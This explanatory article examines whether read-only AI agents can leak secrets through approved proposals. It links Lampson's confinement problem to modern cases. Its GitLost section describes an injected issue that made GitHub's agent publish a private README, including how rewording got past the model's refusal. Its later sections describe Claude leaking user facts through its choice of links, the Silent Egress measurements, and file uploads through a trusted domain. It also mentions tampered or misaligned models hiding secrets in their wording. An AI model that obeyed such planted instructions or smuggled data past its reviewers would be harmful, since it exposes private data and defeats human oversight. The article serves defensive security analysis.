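# Can a Read-Only AI Agent Leak Secrets Through Its Approved Proposals?

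## The agent that only proposes, and the confinement problem of 1973

A read-only AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that can read data but can change the outside world only by submitting proposals. A proposal may be a comment, a code patch or a new label on a bug report. A person or an automatic check, called the approval gate, decides whether it takes effect. Companies like this arrangement because it limits damage. Anthropic tells developers that they can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to live systems. But the agent may still leak secrets, because it may have read everything in the database and some of its proposals become public.

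Suppose a software company has a public help page where anyone can post questions. The company's agent reads each question, looks through private files (source code, contracts, internal bug reports) and drafts a reply. An employee reads the draft and approves or rejects it, and approved replies appear on the page. The agent never posts to the page itself. The files also contain secrets, such as a security flaw the company has not yet fixed, or talks about a sale. Can an outsider who watches the page, called the receiver, learn any of these secrets from the replies?

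Two designs published in 2026 implement the gate in software. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), the model can propose only actions from a fixed, finite vocabulary, and a checker that contains no language model allows or denies each proposal. Under the paper's theorem, if the checker works correctly and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is outside the vocabulary or that the checker denies. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a policy engine checks the complete request, and a separate executor verifies the approval before it fetches the data and makes the external call. Both designs control which actions happen. The first paper describes its theorem as a guarantee of authorization, not of the model's behaviour. Once the checker allows a reply, the guarantee does not cover the information in the reply's words.

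Information theory uses bits to measure how much information a channel carries. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. An output that can take N distinguishable forms carries at most log₂ N bits, so an agent that picks one of eight equally acceptable wordings can convey up to three bits through that choice alone. A channel's capacity is the most it can carry per use or per second.

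### Error, injection and tampering

The simplest way for a secret to get into a reply is by mistake, without any attack. An agent passes the output of one tool to the next. For example, it fetches a file, picks out what seems relevant and puts that into a message. *AgentRaft* (2026), a paper on detecting such over-exposure, locates the risk in this transfer, where the agent can send an outside recipient more private material than the user intended. On the help page, the agent might explain a failed export by quoting an internal bug report that names another customer. An attentive employee can catch this because the name appears in plain text.

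Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent obeys as an instruction. The entry for *prompt injection* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by a more trusted party. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model complies. Specialists call this form indirect because the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system.

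The post's title compares prompt injection with an old attack on databases, in which something typed into a form runs as a command. Engineers fixed that problem by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model doesn't distinguish between the two, because it only predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises developers to use ordinary software to limit what the system can do. The post also repeats a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing text from some party should drop to that party's privileges. On the help page, the questions come from strangers, who aren't allowed to see the private files. Under this rule, an agent that reads their questions can't see the files either, so the company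 loses most of what it wanted the agent for. A stranger could also extract secrets fairly directly there, because the same person can post the question and read the answer.

Finally, someone may have trained the model to leak, or tampered with it. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, distinguishes several kinds of compromise that discussions of AI backdoors tend to conflate. A hidden rule can sit in the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. It can also sit in the agent's stored memory, a plug-in or a configuration file while the weights stay clean. Researchers have built all of these in the laboratory, often with high success rates. From outside, each may look the same as a one-off prompt injection, but the evidence and the remedy differ. Replacing the model, for example, does not fix a poisoned memory. Matsuoka adds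 that a model running locally without network access has no means of its own to send data out, whatever its weights encode. Posting an agent's approved drafts on a public page gives it such a means.

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws nearly the same distinctions, listing attacks through hostile data, models with deliberately placed backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens confidentiality anyway. The last group covers more than honest error, because NIST's examples include models that pursue misaligned objectives. For the employee who reviews proposals, such a model belongs with the tampered one, since either might word its proposals to get secrets past a reader. The official terminology is still changing. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on 9 November, this time centred on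 agents, and is taking comments until 18 December.

An employee looking at a draft cannot tell which of these is behind it. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, therefore assumes the worst case. The attacker already controls what the agent tries to send and when, and knows what defences are in place. A defence that holds against this attacker also covers most accidents, but a filter that catches names quoted by mistake may do little against an agent that avoids quoting them.

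### The customer, the service and its owner

The problem is half a century older than these agents. Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, described it in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run a borrowed program, called the service, on confidential data that the program's owner should not see. The problem is how the customer can use the service and be sure that it does not pass the data to its owner.

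Lampson observes that the service can injure the customer in two ways. It may do its job badly, but then the customer has the faulty results and can demand compensation. It may also leak the customer's data, and then there will generally be no sign that anything happened. The approval gate on the help page has the same weakness, because a reply that answers the question correctly and also carries a secret gives the employee no reason to reject it.

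In the agent's case, the company is the customer, the agent is the service, and the receiver takes the owner's place. The analogy is imperfect because Lampson's owner supplied the program, whereas the receiver on the help page may have no connection with whoever built the model. Prompt injection makes up for this difference by letting a stranger give the agent instructions while it runs.

Lampson lists seven possible leaks and sorts the channels they use into three kinds. Storage channels are places that the service can write to and an unconfined program can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels are, in his words, "not intended for information transfer at all".

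| Leak in Lampson's list | Kind of channel | Counterpart on the help page |
|---|---|---|
| 0. The service remembers the data until its owner next calls it | Storage | The agent keeps notes between questions, and a later reply draws on them |
| 1. The service writes to a permanent file in the owner's directory | Storage | The agent saves a file where outsiders can read it |
| 2. The service creates a temporary file and gives the owner access | Storage | A short-lived preview of the draft is open to outsiders |
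| 3. The service sends a message to a program the owner controls | Storage | The agent sends an email or a web request itself |
| 4. The service encodes data in the bill | Legitimate | The reply carries more than an answer |
| 5. The service reads files that the owner can write, and so locks them | Storage | The agent opens a document that an outsider can edit, and the outsider can see that someone has it open |
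| 6. The service varies the load it puts on the machine | Covert | Replies come sooner or later depending on the secret |

Removing the agent's write access prevents leaks 1 to 3, provided the company has found every place where the agent could write. But leak 5 requires only permission to read. On the systems Lampson had in mind, a lock stopped one program from writing to a file while another was reading it. An owner who tried to write to the file could therefore tell whether the service had it open, which conveyed one bit of information. Lampson proposes that the operating system copy the file when someone tries to write to it, so that the attempt doesn't reveal whether the file is being read. He says the hard part is identifying all the kinds of storage that the system provides.

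In Leak 6, the service varies how heavily it computes, and another program running at the same time detects the changes in the machine's speed. This signal is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson points out that suitable coding can get it through reliably however small the effect on performance, as long as the effect is not zero.

The bill, leak 4, matters most for the proposing agent. The owner must get a copy of it, so the customer cannot suppress it. If the service writes the bill, it can make the amount depend on the data. Lampson thinks that restricting the form of bills can reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits". For example, a bill that must be a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000 can carry just under ten bits. A reply on a help page is like a bill with hardly any restriction on its form. It contains several sentences of free text, which the company wants published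 and the receiver is allowed to read. GitHub's agents have already put private code into a comment that they had permission to post.

Later writers changed what Lampson's terms meant, which can mislead readers who move from his paper to newer work. Kemmerer, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), counted both storage and timing channels as covert and acknowledged in a footnote that this differed from Lampson's usage. By 1999, according to Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Kemmerer's usage had become normal, and legitimate channels had become examples of "information hiding". Lampson's division suits the proposing agent better because it separates the text that the company means to publish from side effects that nobody meant as a message.

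The US National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) gives a reason to deal with permitted channels before covert ones. It considers systems with ordinary access rules, under which users decide who may open their files. The operating system cannot tell whether a program acting for a user is releasing information legitimately, so a Trojan horse (a useful program with a hidden purpose) can send the data out through permitted requests. The guide concludes that in such a system it is not meaningful to ask what the program might do with covert channels. A company that lets its agent publish free text is in much the same position, and has little to gain from smoothing out the timing of replies before it has dealt with their wording.

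### Isolation, transitivity and masking

Lampson requires that a confined program be unable to leak, even if confinement stops some programs from working. His first rule is that the program keep nothing from one call to the next. This rule helps less in the help page case than in the case of his customer, whose data came with the call and was gone afterward. The company's private files are still there when the next question comes, so an agent with no memory can consult them again and leak another piece.

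Total isolation, a rule that forbids a program to call any other program, is enough to confine a program without memory. Lampson dismisses the rule as impractical because even an innocent request to the operating system counts as a call. If the rule applied to the agent, nobody would receive the replies it drafts.

A milder rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is confined too. On the help page, this rule covers the search tool, any second agent that the first one consults, and the software that posts the approved reply. The posting software and the platform beneath it act as Lampson's supervisor, the part of the operating system that serves every program. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted. Lampson argues that a supervisor can be trustworthy, but only if the people who write it list and block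 every channel. He doubts that any rigorous method exists for finding all the channels "in any system of even moderate complexity".

Masking deals with the channels that remain by requiring the caller, not the confined program, to determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, this means the customer decides what to pay. Lampson admits this looks absurd at first, but points out that industry buys things this way all the time. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer works out the sum and sends a purchase order, and the vendor may refuse it. A bill that the customer computes from a public price list carries no information from the service to its owner. For covert channels, the supervisor has to enforce what the caller specified, slowing the program down if necessary. Steven Lipner took up the difficulty with time two years later. Where enforcement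 takes too many resources, Lampson's alternative is to accept some leakage and limit the channels' capacity.

On the help page, the approval gate is supposed to do the masking, because a company employee has the last word on what is posted publicly. But approving a draft is a weaker check than computing a bill. The customer with the price list can work out the one correct amount without consulting the service, while the employee only chooses between the agent's draft and nothing. If the employee would have approved any of a hundred different replies, the agent's choice among them can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and the employee has no way of noticing. Full masking would require the employee to write the reply from public documents without looking at the draft, which would leave the company with no use for the agent.

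*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) makes the same point with Lampson's billing example. Suppose the billing routine sits inside a complicated proprietary program, and the customer can judge only whether the amount is roughly plausible. She can then no longer produce the bill herself, so masking is no longer possible. Her remaining guarantee is an upper limit on the leak, equal to the estimated capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages.

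How well that limit protects a secret depends on the secret. Millen remarked in 1999 that the most valuable thing on a machine was probably a 512-bit encryption key, and asked how long it would stay secret at even one bit per second. At that rate, the whole key would leak in under nine minutes. Schroeder de Witt argues that a limit on bits need not limit harm at all. An ordinary program is no more likely to leak the most damaging fact in the record than any other fragment, but a capable agent can work out which fact that is and use the whole channel to leak it. If the fact is a yes or a no, such as whether a person has a certain diagnosis or whether a borrower is likely to default, a single bit may cause most of the harm.

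This is a conceptual argument, not a measurement, and it requires the sender and receiver to share enough background to settle on the same fact without discussing it. Schroeder de Witt also grants that ordinary limits on capacity still work when the harm is spread over many bits, since a few bits per reply will not deliver a company's source code in any useful time. But the need for shared background is a weak safeguard on the help page, where an injected instruction could name the fact its author wants to know.

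### Silence, and the four things a leak needs

Even if the company accepts only one wording for each question, the agent can still leak information by choosing whether to propose a reply. Suppose it drafts a reply if the company has an unfixed security flaw and stays silent if not. A receiver who knows of this arrangement, and knows that any draft will be approved, can tell whether the flaw exists by whether a reply arrives. With two distinguishable outcomes, the choice carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit per question. Metere concedes before describing any defence that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending, so the realistic aim is to reduce the channel's capacity and measure what remains.

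Rejecting some drafts reduces this channel's capacity but doesn't close it. If the employee rejects half of all drafts for reasons unrelated to the secret, a missing reply might mean either silence or rejection, and the capacity falls from one bit to about 0.32 bits per question. Rejection alone would reduce it to zero only if the employee rejected every draft. The company could instead apply masking to silence as well, by deciding in advance which questions get a reply and posting a standard one whenever the agent produces nothing. Without some such measure, the leaked bits add up, and twenty questions at one bit each are enough to single out one record among a million.

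A leak therefore needs four things. The agent must have access to the secret. It must be able to encode the secret in some feature of its behaviour. The resulting output, or the absence of one, must get through the gate. A receiver must be able to observe the result and interpret it. There is no leak if changing the secret changes nothing the receiver can see, a property called noninterference.

Kemmerer drew up a similar list for storage channels in operating systems. Sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource, the sender must be able to change it, the receiver must be able to detect the change, and something must start the exchange and keep its steps in order. Kemmerer took access to the secret for granted. His last condition is a useful addition because it shows that sender and receiver need a shared understanding. An accidental leak needs no such understanding,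 since anyone can read a customer's name in plain text. Injected text can supply the understanding along with the instruction to leak, and someone who tampers with a model can build it in beforehand.

Practitioners often use a shorter list, the "lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, all in one context. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents' code on Linux machines, uses it to explain the danger of prompt injection, but acknowledges that isolating a single process cannot separate the three, because a legitimate step often needs them all. The trifecta describes one source of leaks. An agent that reads no untrusted content is safe from instructions hidden there, but it can still quote the wrong file, and a tampered model can still leak secrets if its trigger is in the company's own documents.

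Removing any one of the four is enough to stop a leak, but some are harder to remove than others. *SecureClaw* restricts access: the agent plans with reference numbers, for instance proposing to send invoice "INV_42" to a named colleague, and the executor fetches the invoice only after approval. This suits an agent that moves documents around, but it works less well for the help page, where the agent has to read the bug report to explain the bug. Masking restricts the encoding, but leaves the agent less and less to decide. To restrict the receiver, the company could show each reply only to the person who asked. That would shut out nearly everyone who might be watching, but not the stranger who planted an instruction in the question.

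## GitHub Agentic Workflows: private code published in a permitted comment

GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, offers AI agents that work much like the one on the help page. Each project keeps its files in a repository, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) and comment on other people's issues. They can also offer a change to the code, called a pull request, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it into the project.

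GitHub Agentic Workflows adds an agent to this exchange. A maintainer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues or investigating failed tests, and a compiler turns the description into a job for GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. The job runs on a schedule or in response to an event. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June, and Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the general release to 28 October. On the project's front page, GitHub describes the design as "Read. Propose. Check. Apply." By default, software checks each draft, and no employee reads it unless the maintainer arranges for that.

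### From the agent to the public page

GitHub's March 2026 post *Under the hood* describes the design and its threat model. The company assumes that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, "communicate over unintended channels, and abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". That covers both Lampson's covert channels and his legitimate ones. The project's documentation, *Security Architecture*, repeats the assumption about unintended channels but places side-channel and covert-channel attacks out of scope. The design blocks unapproved network connections and filters what the agent posts, but it doesn't protect against, for example, an agent that signals through the time it takes to answer.

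When an issue triggers a job, software first cleans the issue's text. It disables mentions of other users, neutralises web-page code, removes links to sites the maintainer hasn't approved and cuts off anything beyond half a megabyte, but it leaves instructions in ordinary English unchanged.

The agent then runs in a container, a sealed-off environment on a temporary machine, behind a firewall that lets it reach only listed web addresses. Two credentials stay outside the container. A proxy holds the key for calling the language model, and a gateway controls access to the token for reading from GitHub. The gateway also passes the agent's requests to GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers the site's functions to AI agents through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. In this job, the server offers only read-only functions.

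GitHub wanted its agents to have "zero access to secrets", where "secrets" means credentials such as passwords and access tokens, not private source code. The agent never holds the GitHub token, but it can ask the gateway for any file that the token gives access to. A hijacked agent may therefore still be able to leak the contents of a private repository, even though it can't leak the token.

To post a comment or open a pull request, the agent submits a proposal to a component called safe outputs, which stores it without changing anything on the site. After the agent exits, ordinary software processes the stored proposals. It discards any type of action the maintainer hasn't listed, enforces numerical limits, such as three pull requests per run, and edits the content, for instance by removing links.

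These limits suit the dangers that GitHub describes at this point in the post, such as an agent that floods a project with pointless issues or posts offensive links, but they do much less to reduce the channel's capacity. A comment of 2,000 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters on a standard English keyboard, can take 95²⁰⁰⁰ forms, so it can carry at most 2,000 × log₂ 95, or about 13,000 bits. Lampson's bill in whole dollars could carry ten bits. Readable English carries far less than the maximum, but a comment can still hold a copied page, even under a rule of one comment per run.

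Before the agent's job uploads its results, a separate step searches them for the exact values of credentials named in the workflow and masks all but the first three characters of each. Maintainers can add their own patterns. Without them, the step doesn't detect private prose, private code or any credential that the workflow doesn't name.

The next step is threat detection, in which a second AI agent receives the proposed text, any code changes and the original instructions. By default, it runs on the same engine as the first. It can't write anything or read the repositories. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, this agent checks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code changes. In the April 2026 version of this documentation, finding any one of these stops the job, and so does a failure of the detector itself. GitHub's examples of leaked secrets are again keys,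 tokens, passwords and credentials. To flag a page of private documentation, the detector would have to work out from the text or the instructions that the page came from a private repository.

A separate job with write permission then posts the comment or opens the pull request. The agent's own job never has that permission, so even a fully compromised agent "cannot directly modify repository state", according to GitHub. This guarantee, like those of *SecureClaw* and the deterministic checker, doesn't cover what a permitted comment reveals.

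### GitLost

On 6 July 2026, less than four weeks into the public preview, the security company Noma reported a leak that used this opening. Levi's *GitLost* describes a test on two repositories the researchers controlled, one public and one private. The workflow started whenever a person or an automatic rule assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It also had read access to the owner's other repositories, including the private ones.

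The researchers opened an issue in the public repository that looked like an ordinary business request but contained instructions for the agent. An automatic rule assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README from both repositories. The workflow then posted the text of both files in a comment on the public issue, where anyone could read it. An attacker would have needed no password, organisation membership or programming skill. Levi adds that the attack worked with other triggers.

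No person approved the comment. Automation assigned the issue, started the agent and posted the result, and no step waited for a human decision.

Levi says that GitHub had guardrails meant to prevent this, and that after repeated attempts a change in the issue's wording led the model to reframe its output instead of refusing. This sounds more like a failure of the model's own training to refuse than of the later checks, which judge or edit an answer but don't write one. GitHub's documentation and the outcome of the test together indicate how the comment fared at each stage:

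| Stage | Result for the GitLost comment |
|---|---|
| Cleaning of the incoming issue | Left the request intact, because it was in ordinary English |
| Read-only access | Held: the agent itself changed nothing |
| Permitted kinds of action | Passed: the maintainer had allowed comments |
| Limit on number | Passed: the leak needed one comment |
| Removal of credentials and links | Not designed to recognise a private README |
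| Threat detection | On by default, so it either missed the leak or was off |
| Approval by a person | Absent |

Most of these checks worked as designed. Threat detection was the only automatic check that could have recognised the leak, and it depended on a model's judgement. The agent copied the file in plain text through an output the owner wanted it to have, so it didn't need steganography or a covert channel. This is leak 4 in Lampson's list, with a comment in place of the bill.

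### Tracking where the data came from

GitHub also had a defence called integrity filtering, which hides material from the agent if the project doesn't trust its author enough. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from the company's research group, GitHub Next, describes the levels of trust. Merged code ranks highest, followed by "approved" material from owners, members and collaborators, "unapproved" material from outside contributors, and material from strangers. The maintainer sets the minimum level and can raise a single issue to "approved" with a label or a thumbs-up.

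GitHub states in its reference page on the filter that public repositories get the approved level automatically if the maintainer doesn't choose one. That level should hide a stranger's issue, so it is unclear how the issue in Noma's test reached the agent. The workflow may have used a lower level, which GitHub recommends for agents that sort reports from the community, or the default may have been introduced after the test. The issue may also have bypassed the filter. The filter acts on what the agent fetches through its GitHub tools, but the text of the triggering issue can reach the agent through the cleaning step instead.

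Even a strict setting might not have stopped this attack. The issue looked like a reasonable request, and a maintainer who gave it a thumbs-up would have raised the attacker's text to the approved level.

Integrity labels record how far to trust data. To stop a leak, the system also needs secrecy labels, which record where the data came from. GitHub Next had already acknowledged that the workflows tracked secrecy labels but did "not yet prevent leaks to unauthorized destinations", and that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks from one repository to another. Under its planned rule, an agent that has read a private repository carries that repository's tag and can write only to places with the same tag. A public issue doesn't have that tag, so enforcing this rule would have blocked the GitLost comment whatever its wording, even if no one had noticed the attack. In a March post, GitHub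 had promised controls based on whether a repository is public or private "in the coming months".

Part of the mechanism existed by April. GitHub's *MCP Gateway* (2026), the manual for version 0.3.1, describes how each output server gets a list of the secrecy tags it accepts. If the agent may read one named private repository, the list names that repository. If the agent may read every repository its token can access, the list becomes a wildcard and the server accepts everything, so the check is weakest for the agents with the widest access. GitHub's reference page also gives "all" as the default when a maintainer sets a trust level but no list of repositories.

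The best evidence of what GitHub enforces now is a pull request it merged on 12 July, six days after Levi's post. GitHub's *feat* (2026) lets maintainers switch off two protections against flows from private to public, which implies that both are otherwise on. One, `forcePublicRepos`, overrides the workflow's own setting at run time. Its name and the code comments suggest that it restricts the agent to public repositories, presumably when the workflow itself runs in a public one. The other, sink visibility, appears to check whether the place a server writes to is public. If the override works as its name suggests, it would have stopped GitLost early by preventing the agent from fetching the private README.

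GitHub didn't mention GitLost in its description of the change. It explained that the compiler had fallen behind the gateway's specification, which already defined both settings. The date alone therefore doesn't show that the change was a response to Noma. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, an article on Noma's findings, reported that GitHub had not yet documented the flaw.

A maintainer can switch off both protections with one line in the workflow file. The compiler rejects that line in strict mode, which GitHub's March post describes as the default. In strict mode, the maintainer can still exempt individual servers from the sink-visibility check by listing them. GitHub's default has therefore apparently been to block flows from private to public since July at the latest, unless the maintainer writes down an exception.

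InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't protect a workflow whose author grants write permission directly or adds custom jobs. The general release also added enclaves, which Rojas says are designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

The July protections concern flows from private to public repositories, not leaks between private ones. Under the April manual, an agent that may read all of one owner's repositories gets an output list that accepts private data from any of them. That list alone would not stop the agent from copying a file from a repository that only the legal department can read into one that contractors can also read.

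### Publication before approval

A similar leak was possible a year earlier in a system with no buffer. In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on users of GitHub's MCP server. In their set-up, the server connected a general assistant such as Claude Desktop to the account of a user with one public and one private repository. The researchers planted instructions in an issue on the public repository. The assistant read the issue, then read private material and put private information about the user into a pull request that outsiders could see. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies the lethal trifecta in this single server, with pull requests as the means of sending data out.

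The 2025 assistant could open pull requests itself, while the 2026 agent could only propose a comment for another job to post. The outcome was the same, and in both cases the attacker needed only an action the owner had already permitted.

GitHub's response to the danger in its MCP server had the same gap as the later workflows. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the server's calls to public repositories for credentials and blocking any it found, though users could generally override the block (GitHub, 2025). This helps when someone has tricked an agent into pasting an access token, but it doesn't protect a private README or facts about a person, because neither contains a credential.

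The 2025 case also shows a weakness in using pull requests as proposals. A pull request protects the project's code from an untrusted agent, since nothing changes until a maintainer merges it. But on a public repository, anyone can read a pull request as soon as it opens, so the maintainer's review comes too late to keep its text private. Rejecting or deleting the pull request doesn't remove copies people have already made, and a receiver who planted the instruction will be watching for the result.

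Requiring approval before merging therefore helps protect the quality and safety of the code, but not confidentiality, because a job can expose a secret as soon as it opens the pull request. Once a comment is posted, the only decision left is whether to remove it. A company could truthfully report that people review every change its agents make to its software, even if no one reviews what those agents disclose.

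The July pull request contains an example from GitHub's own repository, which is public. One of the company's agents proposed a change, and the threat detector failed to produce a result. Because the detector was in warn mode, the system didn't stop the job. It published the proposal as a new pull request, GitHub's *[review] feat*, with a notice that manual review was required before any further automation. The stated reason was an agent failure, and nothing suggests that the proposal contained a secret. If it had, outsiders could have read the secret before a maintainer reviewed the proposal.

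By November, GitHub described the response to threat findings as a "block or review policy" that the maintainer configures. Either choice can work for a malicious code change, because the code does no harm in the project until someone merges it. But review of a suspected secret helps only if it happens before publication.

According to Rojas, a workflow's author can require a reviewer before any write job runs, so that a person sees the proposal while it is still in the buffer. GitHub also offers a staged mode that previews every output without writing anything. In the GitLost test, a reviewer would have seen the whole README, which is about as easy to check as a proposal can be. They would still have had to recognise that it came from a private repository, in reply to what looked like a genuine business request. How reliably people make such judgements needs to be tested, and no reviewer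 can judge hidden content. The delay also reduces the benefit of having an agent that answers issues on its own.

### Misconfiguration, or a flaw with no fix?

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributes the leak to the agent's configuration. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* supports this reading, because a workflow can't read other repositories by default. Someone has to add a personal access token that gives it access to them. If the agent takes requests from strangers, the token gives it more privileges than those strangers have, which breaks the rule that David C passed on. On this view, the remedy is a token that gives access to fewer repositories.

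According to The Next Web, Noma says no change to the code can fix the flaw. Levi attributes the leak to prompt injection, which David C warned may never be fully preventable. The researchers tried several variations of the wording, including the one that got past the model's refusal. If the model were trained to refuse that version, an attacker could still look for another.

Noma's argument is strong for prompt injection but goes too far for this leak. Ordinary software can stop the agent from reading the private file, or refuse to post data labelled private on a public page. Neither measure requires the model to recognise an attack, and GitHub's July settings appear to include both. With either in place, the agent might still obey the stranger's instruction, but it could not publish the private data.

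The word "misconfiguration", on the other hand, puts too much of the blame on the maintainer. GitHub was promoting work across several repositories. Its June announcement quotes Alex Devka of the car retailer Carvana praising the use of agents for "changes that span multiple repositories", and its documentation directs readers to guides for such workflows. An agent that answers public issues, a token for several repositories and permission to comment were all supported features, and the system compiled and ran a workflow that combined them. The combination was dangerous, but a maintainer who checked each feature separately would have found a read-only agent with an apparently harmless permission to reply.

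GitLost is better described as an unsafe combination of supported settings, which software can detect and refuse. But an agent confined to public repositories can't answer a public question whose answer depends on private code, so a maintainer who needs those answers has to declare an exception. If the exception covers both of the July protections, the agent is in roughly the same position as the one Noma tested, and only the threat detector and any reviewer the maintainer has added can stop private content from appearing in a comment.

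## Links, screenshots and approval records: leaks outside the reviewed proposal

In the GitLost test, the private file leaked in a comment, which a reviewer could have read before it was posted if the maintainer had required a review. An agent can also leak data through steps that nobody treats as proposals, such as opening a web page, showing a colleague a screenshot or saving a record of what the user has approved. In 2026, researchers found leaks of all three kinds.

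### A web address is also a message

A program opens a web page by sending the page's address to the site's server, which returns the page. Developers call this reading because it normally changes nothing on the server. But the site's owner can record every address visitors request, including any text after the site's name. If the help-page agent put a customer's name in an address it requested from a stranger's site, the stranger would learn the name even if no page existed there, and no employee would have seen a draft. This is leak 3 on Lampson's list, and removing the agent's write access prevents it only if the company counts web requests as writing.

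Anthropic restricted the tool that its assistant, Claude, uses to open web pages. Willison quotes the company's September 2025 documentation in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, a collection of blog posts about such leaks. Claude could not compose an address itself and could open only those that the user had provided or that had come from an earlier search or fetch. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so if a hostile page tells Claude to add private answers to an address and open it, the request fails even if the model tries to obey. Anthropic warned at the time that some "residual risk" remained.

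Ayush Paul, a software developer, found part of that risk in Claude's chat service. The service remembers users through a daily summary of recent conversations, which it adds to every new one, and a tool for searching older ones. In *The Memory Heist*, Paul (2026) describes first asking Claude to open an address that contained Paul's own name. The web-fetching tool blocked the request, but it did let Claude follow links on a page it had already fetched. A site's owner decides which links its pages contain, so the owner can offer a set of addresses and learn something from the one Claude picks. Every request satisfies the rule because Claude composes none of the addresses.

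Paul's site posed as a security check for AI visitors and led Claude through a series of pages, each with 27 links. Claude's choices of link revealed the name, home city and employer of the account's user, while the conversation looked innocuous. Each choice carried at most log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. In *אִם יִרְצֶה הַשֵּׁם*, dyb estimates that roughly 30 requests were enough for all three facts.

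According to Willison's *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026), Anthropic replied that it had already found the gap internally, and it has since stopped the tool from following links inside the pages it fetches. Claude is now less useful for research because it can't go from a table of contents to a chapter unless the chapter also appears in a search or the user pastes in its address.

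The fix reduces how much information the channel can leak, but doesn't eliminate the leak. Someone who owns two of the search results can still see which one Claude opened. This channel can leak much less than Paul's because the attacker no longer writes the list of choices or extends it after every request. Claude also still writes its own search terms, which go to whoever runs the search service.

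### How often a hidden instruction works

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) used a test system at eBay to measure how often such attacks succeed and which defences stop them, neither of which Paul's demonstration shows. "Egress" means data leaving a system, and the paper calls it silent when the agent's answer gives no sign of it.

Their agent ran on a small open model with seven billion parameters. In every run, the user asked it to summarise a web page. The software fetched the page and put its title, description and text into the model's context, which also contained a made-up secret. The page included an instruction to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through a redirect, and whether the instruction was to make one request or several. They ran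 each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 further runs with harmless pages. The answer to the user looked harmless in 95% of the successful attacks, so an employee who reviewed only the summaries would have missed nearly all of them.

Splitting the secret across several requests made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 185 of 240 such runs, compared with 238 of 240 when the instruction asked for a single request. But splitting the secret also left less for a filter to find in each request, which matters for a gate that judges requests separately.

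The researchers then tested defences on one of the combinations, again with 30 runs each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which a request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Warning in the model's instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 30 | 30 |
| Warning and markers together | 17 | 17 |
| List of permitted domains | 30 | 0 |

The list works whatever the model does, while the warning and the markers work only if the model follows them. The agent followed the page's instructions every time, and ordinary software blocked the request.

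Lan and colleagues report perfect scores for several other filters too, but these are harder to trust. One blocked addresses containing certain suspicious words, and the test server's address contained one of those words. With two others, which inspected the data in the address, the agent's attempts fell to 23% and 0% of runs. A filter that acts after the agent has made its request shouldn't affect how often the agent tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided suspicious-looking data in these runs, but they don't explain how it would have known the filter was on.

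The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by placing the secret directly in the context and giving the model almost no other instructions, so the 88% is not an estimate for today's commercial products. They argue that stronger models may be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions and use tools more reliably, but they tested only one small model. Paul's experience suggests the opposite, since simple injections worked poorly on Claude and the attack needed a believable story.

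The domain list's success depends on which domains are on it, not on the model. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was plainly not on their list. They acknowledge that a real attacker could go through a trusted site that is compromised or redirects visitors elsewhere.

Data can leak even through a trusted site that is working normally. In January 2026, Willison described a leak that the security company PromptArmor had found in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that by default could contact only listed domains. One of these was Anthropic's own service for developers, and an injected instruction could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker's account there. A domain list controls which company receives a request, but many companies store data for anyone who signs up.

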